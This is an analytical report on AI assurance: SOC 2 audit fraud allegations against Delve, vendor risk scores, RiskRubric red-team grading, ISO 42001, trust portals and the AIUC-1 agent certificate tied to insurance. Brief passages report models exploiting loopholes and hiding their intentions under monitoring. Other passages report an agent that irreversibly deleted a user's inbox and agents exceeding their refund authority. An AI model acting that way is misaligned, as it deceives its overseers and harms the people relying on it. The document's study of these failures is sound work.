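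Templates can account for the matching descriptions, but neither statement explains how 259 drafts came to report the same events, or why they contained an accountant's favourable findings before the accountant had tested anything. Delve's decision to remove auditors who fell below its standards is also hard to reconcile with its assurance, two weeks earlier, that the network consisted of established and accredited firms. Delve may have just discovered a problem with some of them, but the decision is not an admission that it wrote their conclusions.

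### After the allegations

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly told other founders that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down.

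Days before the removal, a second DeepDelver post accused Delve of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own. Kaushik replied that the licence allowed commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt the code. Either accusation could have ended Delve's relationship with Y Combinator, so the removal does not show what Y Combinator thought of the audits.

Several AI companies that had used Delve responded publicly, and Sherry reports what they did:

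- Lovable, which makes an AI coding tool, said it had already moved to Vanta in the last quarter of 2025.
- Wispr Flow began an internal audit, found gaps "between policy and implementation", and hired Drata.
- Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, said it was hiring an independent auditor to check its controls.
- 11x, which sells an AI sales representative, said it would change provider.

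Wispr Flow's response is the most informative because the company checked its own systems and found that they did not match some of its written policies. This fits the allegation that clients adopted policies they had not put into practice. However, it does not establish who wrote the audit findings, and companies with honest audits also find such gaps.

A class action filed on 21 April in a federal court in northern California names Delve, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software, so it has an interest in the story. The complaint sets out the plaintiffs' allegations and is not itself evidence that they are true.

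IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if Delve's certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. Some of Delve's clients process American patients' health data, which federal law requires them to protect regardless of an audit report's findings. A client that believed its report was sound might therefore have been breaking the law unknowingly.

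### What the accountants changed

American accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work, usually every three years. The firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes an alert about SOC 2 that the AICPA sent its reviewers in May 2026. The article does not mention Delve. It says that some firms rely too much on outside platforms, and that SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards (peer reviewers call such work "nonconforming").

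The alert warns reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines seem unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, the reviewer may pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

The change matters because a copied report can look good until somebody compares it with another copy. If half of a firm's reports come from one template and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of getting at least two copies is 81%. The chance falls to 26% if only a fifth are copies, and to zero if the reviewer picks only one report.

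A finding of nonconforming work makes a firm more likely to have a deficiency recorded in its own peer review report, and to have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June the AICPA's staff also planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose engagements. Some reviews also get enhanced oversight, in which a specialist checks the reviewer's work on a particular engagement.

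Comparing files should catch an accountant who signs the same text 259 times. It would be less likely to catch one who has a language model reword each report, which costs almost nothing. Peer reviewers inspect the accountant's file but do not go back to the client to check whether its laptops are encrypted. The back-checks in Gujarat were a stronger test because the second inspector measured the same chimney as the first.

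The AICPA is also considering a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating accounting firms a badge. The badge could help buyers tell thorough firms from careless ones, but only if careless firms cannot earn it.

### One firm or the whole market

If the allegations are true, Delve may still have been an exception. DeepDelver, who had worked with several other platforms, had never heard of one that generated the auditor's conclusions. Lovable's SOC 2 report came from a different accounting firm, Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver found that the report's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, even though its description and control list came from Delve's templates. Delve's platform could therefore produce a report with real testing when a different firm was the auditor. Clients also moved to rivals quickly once the allegations were public, so a platform can lose customers by cheating.

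The problem may go beyond Delve. In its defence, Delve says the accounting firms in its network also serve other platforms. If so, doubts about those firms extend to those platforms' clients. DeepDelver claims to have approached an audit firm directly, without going through a platform, and been quoted less than $2,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together. The AICPA's warnings also concern high-volume firms in general. The accounting commentator Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that the market had already turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise".

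This shows that the incentives that could lead a platform to write accountants' conclusions are common, but not that other platforms do so. The supplier wants a report to close a deal, the platform wants to deliver it quickly, the accountant wants more referrals, and many purchasers never read past the cover. Delve's clients left after a leak. Leaks are much rarer than hurried audits, so the threat of losing clients may not have restrained anyone beforehand.

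Peer reviewers' comparisons could help settle the matter. If they check high-volume firms that had nothing to do with Delve and find few copied tests, the single-firm explanation becomes more plausible. Buyers can make similar comparisons on a smaller scale, since many already hold SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers. They can compare reports by the same accounting firm, and ask a supplier for the penetration test mentioned on its trust portal.

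## Vendor risk platforms and what AI developers publish for purchasers

A SOC 2 report is usually one of several documents that a purchaser collects before signing a contract. Large organisations can have hundreds of suppliers, so many use a vendor risk platform, which collects documents and outside data on suppliers and turns them into risk scores. The purchaser normally pays for the platform, so a developer that dislikes its score cannot pressure the platform by withholding a fee. But much of the platform's information comes from the developer itself or from raters that the developer pays.

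### From questionnaire to approval

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI developer's chatbot to summarise patient records. Someone looks up the developer on the platform, which may already have a profile of it. Nudge Security's *Is OpenAI safe?*, for example, lists OpenAI's security certificates, hosting locations, privacy policy and bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws). Its SOC 2 entry reads only "Compliant" and omits any exceptions the accountant recorded.

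The hospital then asks the developer for whatever the profile lacks, such as the full SOC 2 report, a recent penetration test and the contract that American law requires for patient data. It may also send a questionnaire, although some developers have answered a standard one in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for online services, runs a public registry of these answers. xAI has had an entry there for its chatbot Grok since 19 January 2026, according to the alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026). Suppliers answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about which security controls exist, with space to explain, and nobody else has to confirm the answers.

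The platform may add an outside-in security score. Raters such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard can scan the internet-facing parts of a company's network without the company's permission. They look for unpatched servers, weak encryption and signs that criminals control some of the machines. Finally, someone at the hospital checks all this against the hospital's rules and approves the chatbot, rejects it or sets conditions, such as keeping patients' names out of it.

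Platforms differ in how they calculate a score. Kovrr, which sells software for measuring cyber and AI risk, offers a free catalogue of AI suppliers. In Kovrr's *Instantly Assess Third-Party AI Risk for Free*, OpenAI has an overall risk score of 80.56%, where higher is worse:

| Part of the score | OpenAI's result |
|---|---|
| Model and application risk | 56% |
| Business criticality | 100% |
| Data and regulatory exposure | 100% |
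| Company risk | 67% |

Allowing for rounding, the total is a simple average of the four parts. But business criticality depends on how heavily the purchaser relies on the product, and regulatory exposure depends partly on what the purchaser does with it. The catalogue gives a score to anyone who types in "OpenAI", so the score has to rest on assumptions about the purchaser. If OpenAI's models and corporate conduct carried no risk, its total would still be 50%.

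The hospital could use such a score to decide how thoroughly to investigate a supplier. The score would be less useful for choosing between two developers, because the hospital's own needs would contribute the same amount to both scores. Kovrr describes its profiles as support for discussion and decisions, not as a certification.

### Whether outside scans predict breaches

Most published evidence on outside-in scores comes from the raters or from companies that do business with them. Bitsight's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with a database of 2,671 data breaches. Companies rated 400 or below, on Bitsight's scale of 250 to 900, were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as companies rated 700 or above.

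Even when breach rates differ greatly between highly rated and poorly rated companies, most companies in both groups may avoid a breach. If 1% of highly rated companies and 5% of poorly rated ones have a breach in a given year, 95 out of every 100 poorly rated companies do not. The score would help a purchaser decide which supplier to question first, but rejecting every supplier with a low score would mostly exclude companies that would not have had a breach.

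SecurityScorecard reset the weights of its ten factors to fit past breaches, using data on 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019. A score tuned this way will usually fit those breaches better than later ones, so a fair test needs breaches that weren't used to set the weights. SecurityScorecard also had to estimate when each breach began, so it assumed that victims took 90 days to discover one and averaged the factor scores around the estimated date. If the averaging period includes days after the attackers got in, the scan may have picked up signs of the attack itself, which would make the score look more predictive than it was.

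Marsh McLennan, which owns a large insurance broker, has less reason to overstate the ratings' value. In 2022 it found that Bitsight's overall rating and thirteen of its component measures correlated with security incidents. Marsh McLennan chose the method independently, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022). But Bitsight released the results, and a rater can choose to publicise only favourable studies.

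Bitsight has also publicised an academic paper, "Risky Business", which links outside measurements to botnet infections (machines that criminals control remotely). Campanelli, in *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, presents it as evidence that ratings predict breaches. But a company can have an infected laptop without losing any customer data, and one of the academic paper's three authors used to work for Bitsight. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* also reports that Bitsight's ratings predict breaches, while presenting investment factors that IHS Markit built from Bitsight's data.

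These results all point in the same direction, and badly maintained networks should be easier to break into, so the scores probably do help predict breaches. How much they help is harder to judge, because nearly everyone who has measured it here had something to gain from a good result.

The 2017 theft of data on 148 million Americans from Equifax, a credit bureau, illustrates the limits of scanning from outside. Equifax had failed to patch a web server, according to Krebs on Security (2018), and an outside scan might have spotted that. The intruders then made more than 9,000 queries on 48 databases over 76 days. Equifax's tool for inspecting network traffic did not detect the theft because a security certificate had expired, which an outsider would have had little chance of knowing.

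The bigger gap for a purchaser of AI is that a network scan does not test the model. A developer can patch every server and still sell a model that reveals patient records to anyone who asks in the right way.

### Disputes, corrections and rated companies that subscribe

Outside scanners make mistakes, such as counting a server against a company that sold it years ago. In 2017, the US Chamber of Commerce published principles under which rated companies should be able to challenge a score and supply corrections. Under the same principles, whether a company has a commercial agreement with a rater should not directly affect its score.

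The second principle matters because rated companies are often customers too. In a study that Bitsight commissioned, Forrester (2024) interviewed Bitsight customers, who used the service to spend less time on vetting and questionnaires and to report on their own security. Such a customer can cancel its subscription if its own score falls. Moody's and S&P faced a similar conflict when they gave ESG ratings to companies that bought their credit ratings.

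Subscribers may get better scores even if the rater treats everyone alike. Suppose two developers each have ten real faults, and the rater has wrongly recorded five more for each. One developer subscribes, checks its score every week and has the errors removed, while the other never checks. The subscriber has ten recorded faults and the other has fifteen, although their security is equally good. Raters could reduce this problem by showing every rated company its full list of faults for free and correcting everyone's errors on the same terms.

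### How RiskRubric grades a model

The Cloud Security Alliance launched RiskRubric in 2025 to grade AI models. According to Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric*, developers don't have to submit anything, because the ratings draw on public documents and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer therefore can't avoid a bad grade by not applying.

*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes ratings of more than 40 models, refreshed monthly. Each model was tested with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it misbehave. The rating also used the model card, the developer's description of the model. Tools from Noma Security, an AI security company, automated the work, according to *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*. Each model received a score from 0 to 100 on each of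 six "pillars", and these scores were combined into a letter grade from A to F.

Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in a redesign:

| Pillar | What it covers | 2025 weight | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Data sources, training disclosures and licence terms | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | Variation in the model's answers | 20% | 16% |
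| Security | Resistance to jailbreaks, malicious instructions and hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Requests for personal data and leaks of training data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | The model's history and improvement | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its scope and boundaries | 0% | 16% |

The evidence behind a grade can be more useful than the grade. Reavis (2025) explains in *RiskRubric* that testers keep transcripts showing where a model ignored its restrictions, and compare its factual answers with trusted references. A hospital could read the transcripts and block the kinds of request that got past the restrictions. The core ratings were free to browse at launch, and the Alliance planned to offer the full test data to enterprise users.

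Two hundred adversarial prompts are enough to reveal a common weakness but can easily miss a rare one. If one adversarial prompt in 500 makes a model disclose another patient's record, 200 randomly chosen prompts have about a 67% chance of missing the fault. A determined attacker can try thousands of prompts and will refine the ones that nearly work.

### A failing score inside a good grade

A hypothetical model that scores 95 on five pillars and 40 on safety would average about 86 with equal weights. If RiskRubric's total is a simple weighted average of the pillar scores, the model would get about 87 under the 2025 weights and 86 under the 2026 ones. With a safety score of zero, it would still get about 80. The redesign also adjusts scores for the type of product, so an actual total could differ somewhat.

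A hospital that accepts any model with a total of 80 or more would approve this one. It can avoid this by setting a minimum for each pillar, such as 75 for safety, so that high marks for transparency can't make up for a safety score of 40. Reavis describes security teams using RiskRubric in much this way.

A pillar's score can also hide weaknesses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases scores on an attack's impact, its likelihood and how often it succeeds. Raters commonly multiply such numbers. Suppose one attack makes a model insult its users, with an impact of 2 out of 10 and a likelihood of 90%, and another makes it help somebody build a biological weapon, with an impact of 10 and a likelihood of 10%. If each succeeds half the time, multiplying adds 0.9 to the total risk for the insults and 0.5 for the weapon.

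These numbers are invented, but any scale with a fixed maximum has this problem. An impact score of 10 is only five times a score of 2, while the actual harm could be millions of times greater. The rater would have to report the weapons result separately or treat it as an automatic failure.

### Testers with something to sell

Under RiskRubric's 2026 redesign, several outside companies test products with their own software, while the Alliance controls the method. The first companies are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. The redesign also expands RiskRubric to AI agents and to servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models with tools and data. The Alliance planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026.

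The testing companies must keep their raw results for audit, produce stable scores when they repeat a test, and disclose when they grade their own or an affiliate's product. A new confidence index depends on how many companies contributed to a score, even if they all use similar prompts and miss the same faults.

Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the redesign, and the company is offering RiskRubric assessments to AI developers as well as to purchasers and regulators, according to Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*. A developer could therefore become a client of a company that contributes to its public score. The disclosure rule that Catteddu describes covers a tester's own products and those of its affiliates, but not its clients' products.

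There is no evidence that Tumeryk has favoured anyone, but the Alliance could reduce the risk cheaply. It could extend the disclosure rule to clients and have a different tester repeat a random sample of assessments, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

Disputes are likely to become more common if purchasers start relying on the grades. Commentators in a ReversingLabs article expect developers to contest their scores, and warn that a developer could tune a model to score well on the leaderboard without fixing the underlying flaws. The article suggests that RiskRubric's red-teaming makes such tuning harder, but this depends on the testers changing their attacks regularly. Those changes also make it harder to tell whether a model has improved since last month or just faced easier prompts.

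### What ISO 42001 certifies

Purchasers can also look at the certificates that developers display. The one most specific to AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation decides which products and activities the system will cover, adopts a policy, assesses the risks, chooses controls and assigns people to operate them. It then measures the results, corrects what went wrong and repeats the process. A certifier examines whether the organisation has such a system and follows it.

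Coalfire, a compliance assessor, points out that the standard shares its structure with ISO 27001, which covers information security. A developer that has one certificate can therefore reuse much of its system for the other.

According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Suppose one developer requires its models to resist 95% of test attacks before release and another requires 60%. Each writes down its threshold, runs the tests, records the results and has a manager approve each release. Both could be certified, and a purchaser comparing their certificates would see no difference.

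Certifiers are careful about what they promise. On an ISO 27001 certificate for Google, EY CertifyPoint (2025) states that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". That certificate covers security management, but ISO 42001 also certifies a management system.

When Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate, it fairly described the certificate as independent validation of a framework for identifying and reducing risks, and hoped it would give further assurance of its commitment to AI safety. The certificate is decent evidence that Anthropic has people and procedures for managing risk. A certificate like this could help a purchaser considering a small supplier that might have neither. It is much less useful for choosing between the leading developers, since OpenAI and Google have it too.

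### Four developers' trust portals

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* makes an ISO 27001 certificate public but limits the SOC 2 report to customers with an account. The latest report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. According to Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report*, Salesforce also distributes OpenAI's SOC 2 material, and readers must accept binding confidentiality terms on behalf of their employers.

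OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) clearly sets out the scope of three frameworks across eight business products, with six products in scope for all three and two in scope for only two. OpenAI is less clear about who did the checking. Its *Security & privacy* lists "CSA Star Level 1" among its accreditations and says the products have been evaluated by the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, but the badge on the same page reads "Self-Assessment". A purchaser who overlooks the badge could mistake OpenAI's own answers for an outside evaluation.

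Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 for its commercial products, and lets purchasers request copies of the documents. Google Cloud publishes a long table showing which services each certificate and report covers. It also has a fourteen-row table for Gemini for Google Cloud, with "Yes" in every row. Most of the rows concern security, privacy, health data or industry-specific rules, and only ISO 42001 is specific to AI.

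xAI's *Security* describes the company as "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre. xAI's website now uses the name SpaceXSI. Its public security page, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security*, lists practices such as weekly vulnerability scans and a yearly penetration test by outside specialists, but no certificates.

| Developer | Open to anyone | For customers or on request | ISO 42001 |
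|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 certificate, products in scope | SOC 2 report | Certified |
| Anthropic | List of certificates and reports | Copies of the documents | Certified |
| Google | ISO 42001 certificate, services in scope | Further information from sales staff | Certified |
| xAI | Security practices, questionnaire entry for Grok | Details of certifications, under a confidentiality agreement | Cites the standard as a reference |

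Developers have a good reason to restrict SOC 2 reports, which describe their defences in detail that an attacker could use. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published its own *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), though it has a much smaller system to protect than OpenAI does. The restrictions also prevent outsiders from comparing reports from different clients of the same accountant. DeepDelver found the identical findings in Delve's drafts through that kind of comparison.

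### Where the safety information is

Very little of this material concerns what the models do. One exception is a research paper linked from OpenAI's trust portal. OpenAI found that its reasoning models exploit loopholes when they can, and that a second model could catch them by monitoring their written reasoning. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intentions. These findings should affect how much a purchaser trusts a model with an important task.

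Developers usually put information like this in separate safety publications. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists pre-deployment testing, policy tests with outside experts and research on future risks, as well as its ISO 42001 certificate. xAI's safety framework (2026) discusses models' tendency to deceive users and their ability to help with cyberattacks. These are the developers' own accounts, but they cover harms that purchasers can't learn about from a security certificate.

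The most recent Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, gives some idea of how much developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Two team members judged each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average by almost ten points. Each indicator measures disclosure, so a developer earns the same point for publishing an alarming test result as for publishing a reassuring one.

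The groups of indicators closest to safety covered risks, the measures against them in the model, and monitoring after release:

| Developer and model | Risks | Model mitigations | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

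The first two groups have only five indicators each, so a single disclosure moves a score by 20 points. The developers have also replaced these models, and xAI published the framework mentioned above after the index came out. Even so, Google scored low on risks and mitigations despite its long list of certificates, so a developer can evidently hold many certificates while disclosing little about a model's risks.

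None of the 13 companies, even the most open, adequately disclosed how much of the material in its tests had also appeared in its training data. Without that information, a purchaser can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

### What the American government asks for

Federal agencies are large customers and can write their demands into contracts. A cloud service generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a federal security assessment programme, before an agency can use it. The Low and Moderate levels reflect how much damage a breach could do. OpenAI offers separate government versions of ChatGPT and its programming interface that are authorised at both levels, and at Level 2 of the equivalent Texas programme. The authorisation covers the government versions, so a hospital that buys the ordinary product does not get the same assurance.

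The White House budget office has added requirements for buying AI. In April 2025 it told agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 it told agencies buying large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to give feedback. The main aim of the December guidance was to ensure that models are truthful and politically neutral.

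These rules address the model's behaviour more directly than FedRAMP does, but they may not produce much new information about safety. All 13 companies in the transparency index had already disclosed which uses they permit and prohibit. Unless an agency specifies the tests it wants to see, a supplier could meet the minimum with a model card containing either hundreds of pages of tests for dangerous abilities or one page of flattering benchmark scores.

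### Whether purchasers changed what developers disclose

The best evidence that purchasers can make developers more open is that the three most transparent companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be asking harder questions than consumers do. The gap between the four companies that sell mainly to businesses and the others was widest on how companies build their models, including the data and computing power they use. The four earned about five times as many points on average in that area.

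A purchaser's questions about training data may be more about copyright than safety. Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored 39, slightly below the average of 41. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports for the index, compared with three of the other nine. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the gap between the business-focused companies and the rest could partly reflect the effort they put into the index.

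The change over time doesn't support a strong effect on safety disclosure either. The average score fell in 2025, though partly because the indicators changed, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. During the same period, developers kept adding certificates, including Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate. Wan does not expect market forces to improve transparency in many of the areas where it is worst. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle, which suggests they want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

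Purchasers' influence on security and privacy paperwork is easier to believe. Developers write their trust portals for customers, organise them around the documents that customers' security teams request, and let customers see reports that the public can't. But this does not prove that purchasers caused the paperwork to improve, because regulators, insurers and the fear of being hacked would encourage some of the same work.

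A group of hospitals could test whether purchasers can get more than this. It could announce that, from a certain date, it will buy only from developers that publish how often a standard set of attacks succeeds against the version on sale. If developers that sell to hospitals then start publishing these results and similar developers without hospital customers don't, the demand probably caused the change. The hospitals could also check the published rates by running the attacks themselves.

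## AIUC-1: a certificate tied to insurance

When a certified product fails, the rater usually keeps its fee and the buyer bears the loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying to change this for AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with little supervision. AIUC certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. Its founders argue that this gives it a strong reason to certify carefully, because claims on certified agents would reduce its income.

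### What AIUC-1 requires

The standard has six domains, which Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes:

| Domain | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of customer data, training on data without permission |
| Security | Jailbreaks and instructions hidden in text that the agent reads |
| Safety | Harmful answers, and human review of the ones that get flagged |
| Reliability | Invented facts, unauthorised use of tools |
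| Accountability | Approval processes, plans for failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Help with cyberattacks, threats to national security |

Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for certification help, counts 51 requirements in AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. In January 2026 it changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

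AIUC gives an example of the controls in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An agent might issue a refund without authority. To prevent this, the developer restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the size or number of its transactions and records every tool it uses. The developer can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. SOC 2 and ISO 42001 do not require a test like this.

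To get a certificate, a developer first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the developer fix them and then attacks the agents to see whether the safeguards work. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and the agents must undergo new technical tests every quarter.

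According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. These are far better evidence than a written policy. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas ISO 42001 certifiers can get accreditation from an outside body. Schellman was the first AIUC-1 auditor, and the others include Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton.

Schellman says its findings are objective because it assesses but does not advise. AIUC, however, helps developers repair their agents and then tests the repairs, so a bad result may reflect poorly on its own advice.

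Quarterly tests are better than a yearly audit, but an agent can change a lot in three months. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model, new tools or wider permissions. A developer that replaced its agent's model the day after a test could sell the new version for almost three months before the next test. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, also notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

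### Which agents hold the certificate

The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to earn the certificate. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its Field Agents had passed an audit by Schellman. KPMG (2026) followed in August and named four other certificate holders: the customer service company Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. In November BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

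KPMG's certificate covers only aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's own staff by voice to collect their expertise, according to CFO Dive. A client that hears "KPMG is AIUC-1 certified" could easily assume the certificate covers the AI that KPMG uses to audit the client's accounts.

A certificate for an agent doesn't certify the model inside it. AIUC tells the Financial Stability Board that testing only the underlying model can't establish whether a company has an agent under control, because the agent's tools and permissions matter too. Conversely, if Cursor's safeguards block a dangerous request, that doesn't show how the same model behaves in another product. AIUC's founders think their approach could extend to the developers of the underlying models, but expect this to require a separate standard.

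### Where the money goes

Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, two of AIUC's founders, explained its business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Developers pay AIUC a yearly fee of five or six figures, depending on the product, and can buy insurance separately. AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and prices policies for insurers but does not pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of the insurers behind the policies.

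| Payment | From | To | If a certified agent causes an insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification fee | Developer | AIUC | AIUC keeps it |
| Audit fee | Developer | Auditor | The auditor keeps it |
| Premium | Policyholder | Insurer | The insurer pays the claim |
| Commission | Insurer | AIUC | AIUC may earn less |

AIUC's founders and investors have several ties to AI developers. Goldman (2025) reports in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that Kvist was Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, and that Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which had evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nat Friedman led AIUC's $15 million seed round shortly before he joined Meta's superintelligence lab. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested, as did the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who disclosed his investment to listeners.

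Anthropic's deputy security chief has also helped to shape the standard, along with security staff from JPMorgan Chase and other large purchasers. ElevenLabs and Intercom, the company behind Fin, contributed technical advice, and AIUC certifies both. Dattani defends this by saying that people who build agents know which safeguards work. That is surely right, but they could also favour the safeguards they already have. There is no evidence that any of these ties has affected a certificate. They would matter more if AIUC began certifying Anthropic's or Meta's models.

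### One company, four jobs

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser sets out the main criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance they make possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to issuer-pays credit ratings.

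Zeltser also objects that the developer chooses the auditor, which can reward leniency, and decides what the audit covers. Because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", a developer could certify a harmless agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. AIUC could easily close this gap, since it has already proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board.

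AIUC replies that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. Kvist says Moody's had only its reputation at stake when it rated mortgage securities, whereas AIUC has money at stake. Dattani says insurers will tie AIUC's pay to the profit on the policies, so AIUC would earn much less or nothing if losses were large. Kvist adds that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business.

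How much this should reassure a buyer depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a policy on an AI agent costs $100,000 a year. Firm A certifies the agent, earns a 15% commission on the premium, and pays none of the claims. Firm B does the same work for the same commission but must also pay 20% of any claims.

| Claims in the year | Firm A's insurance income | Firm B's insurance income |
|---|---|---|
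| $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| $75,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $15,000 | −$45,000 |

Firm A loses nothing by certifying a dangerous agent, at least until the insurer drops it. Firm B has a reason to be careful, but a weaker one if it also charges for the certificate. A $60,000 certification fee would bring its income before claims to $75,000. Ignoring its other costs, it would then profit from certifying a dangerous agent unless it expected claims of more than $375,000, almost four times the premium.

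AIUC seems to fall between the two firms. Its commission can shrink or disappear, but Dattani did not say that it would have to pay claims. On these numbers, AIUC could lose at most the $15,000 commission on one policy, and it would keep the $60,000 fee. If the developer buys a certificate without insurance, AIUC has no commission to lose. Dattani expects that almost every valuable use of AI will need outside testing but that some won't need insurance.

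The threat of losing the insurers therefore matters more than the commission. It is also more credible than the reputational threat that failed to restrain the bond raters, because insurers see every claim and can compare AIUC's agents with the rest of their business. But it works only for failures that lead to claims.

Even an insurer that bears all the losses itself can profit from covering a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough, so it needs the right price but not necessarily a safe product. If one developer pays $5,000 for $1 million of cover and another pays $50,000 for the same cover on a similar agent, a purchaser may learn more from the difference in premiums than from their identical certificates.

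### Which harms an insurer prices

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but few claims exist for AI agents. Dattani says companies often absorb small losses without reporting them, and that data from even a few years ago would not cover agents. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the pricing of this risk as unsettled. One of its examples is OpenClaw, an agent that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence lab.

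AIUC uses its test results as substitute data. If testers can make an agent leak records, an insurer can estimate what such a leak would cost, because it has paid for data leaks before. But the tests measure how often attacks succeed, not how often attackers will try, so the insurer has to get the number of attacks from another source. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and each success costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is $20,000 with 50 attacks a year and $200,000 with 500.

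Insurers are best at pricing harms that happen often, separately and at moderate cost, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Harms that strike many customers at once are much harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If they fail independently, the insurer expects about $10 million in claims and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If they all run on the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but few insurers would want the second set of policies. AIUC also raises this problem with the Financial Stability Board and suggests tracking how many institutions depend on a common model.

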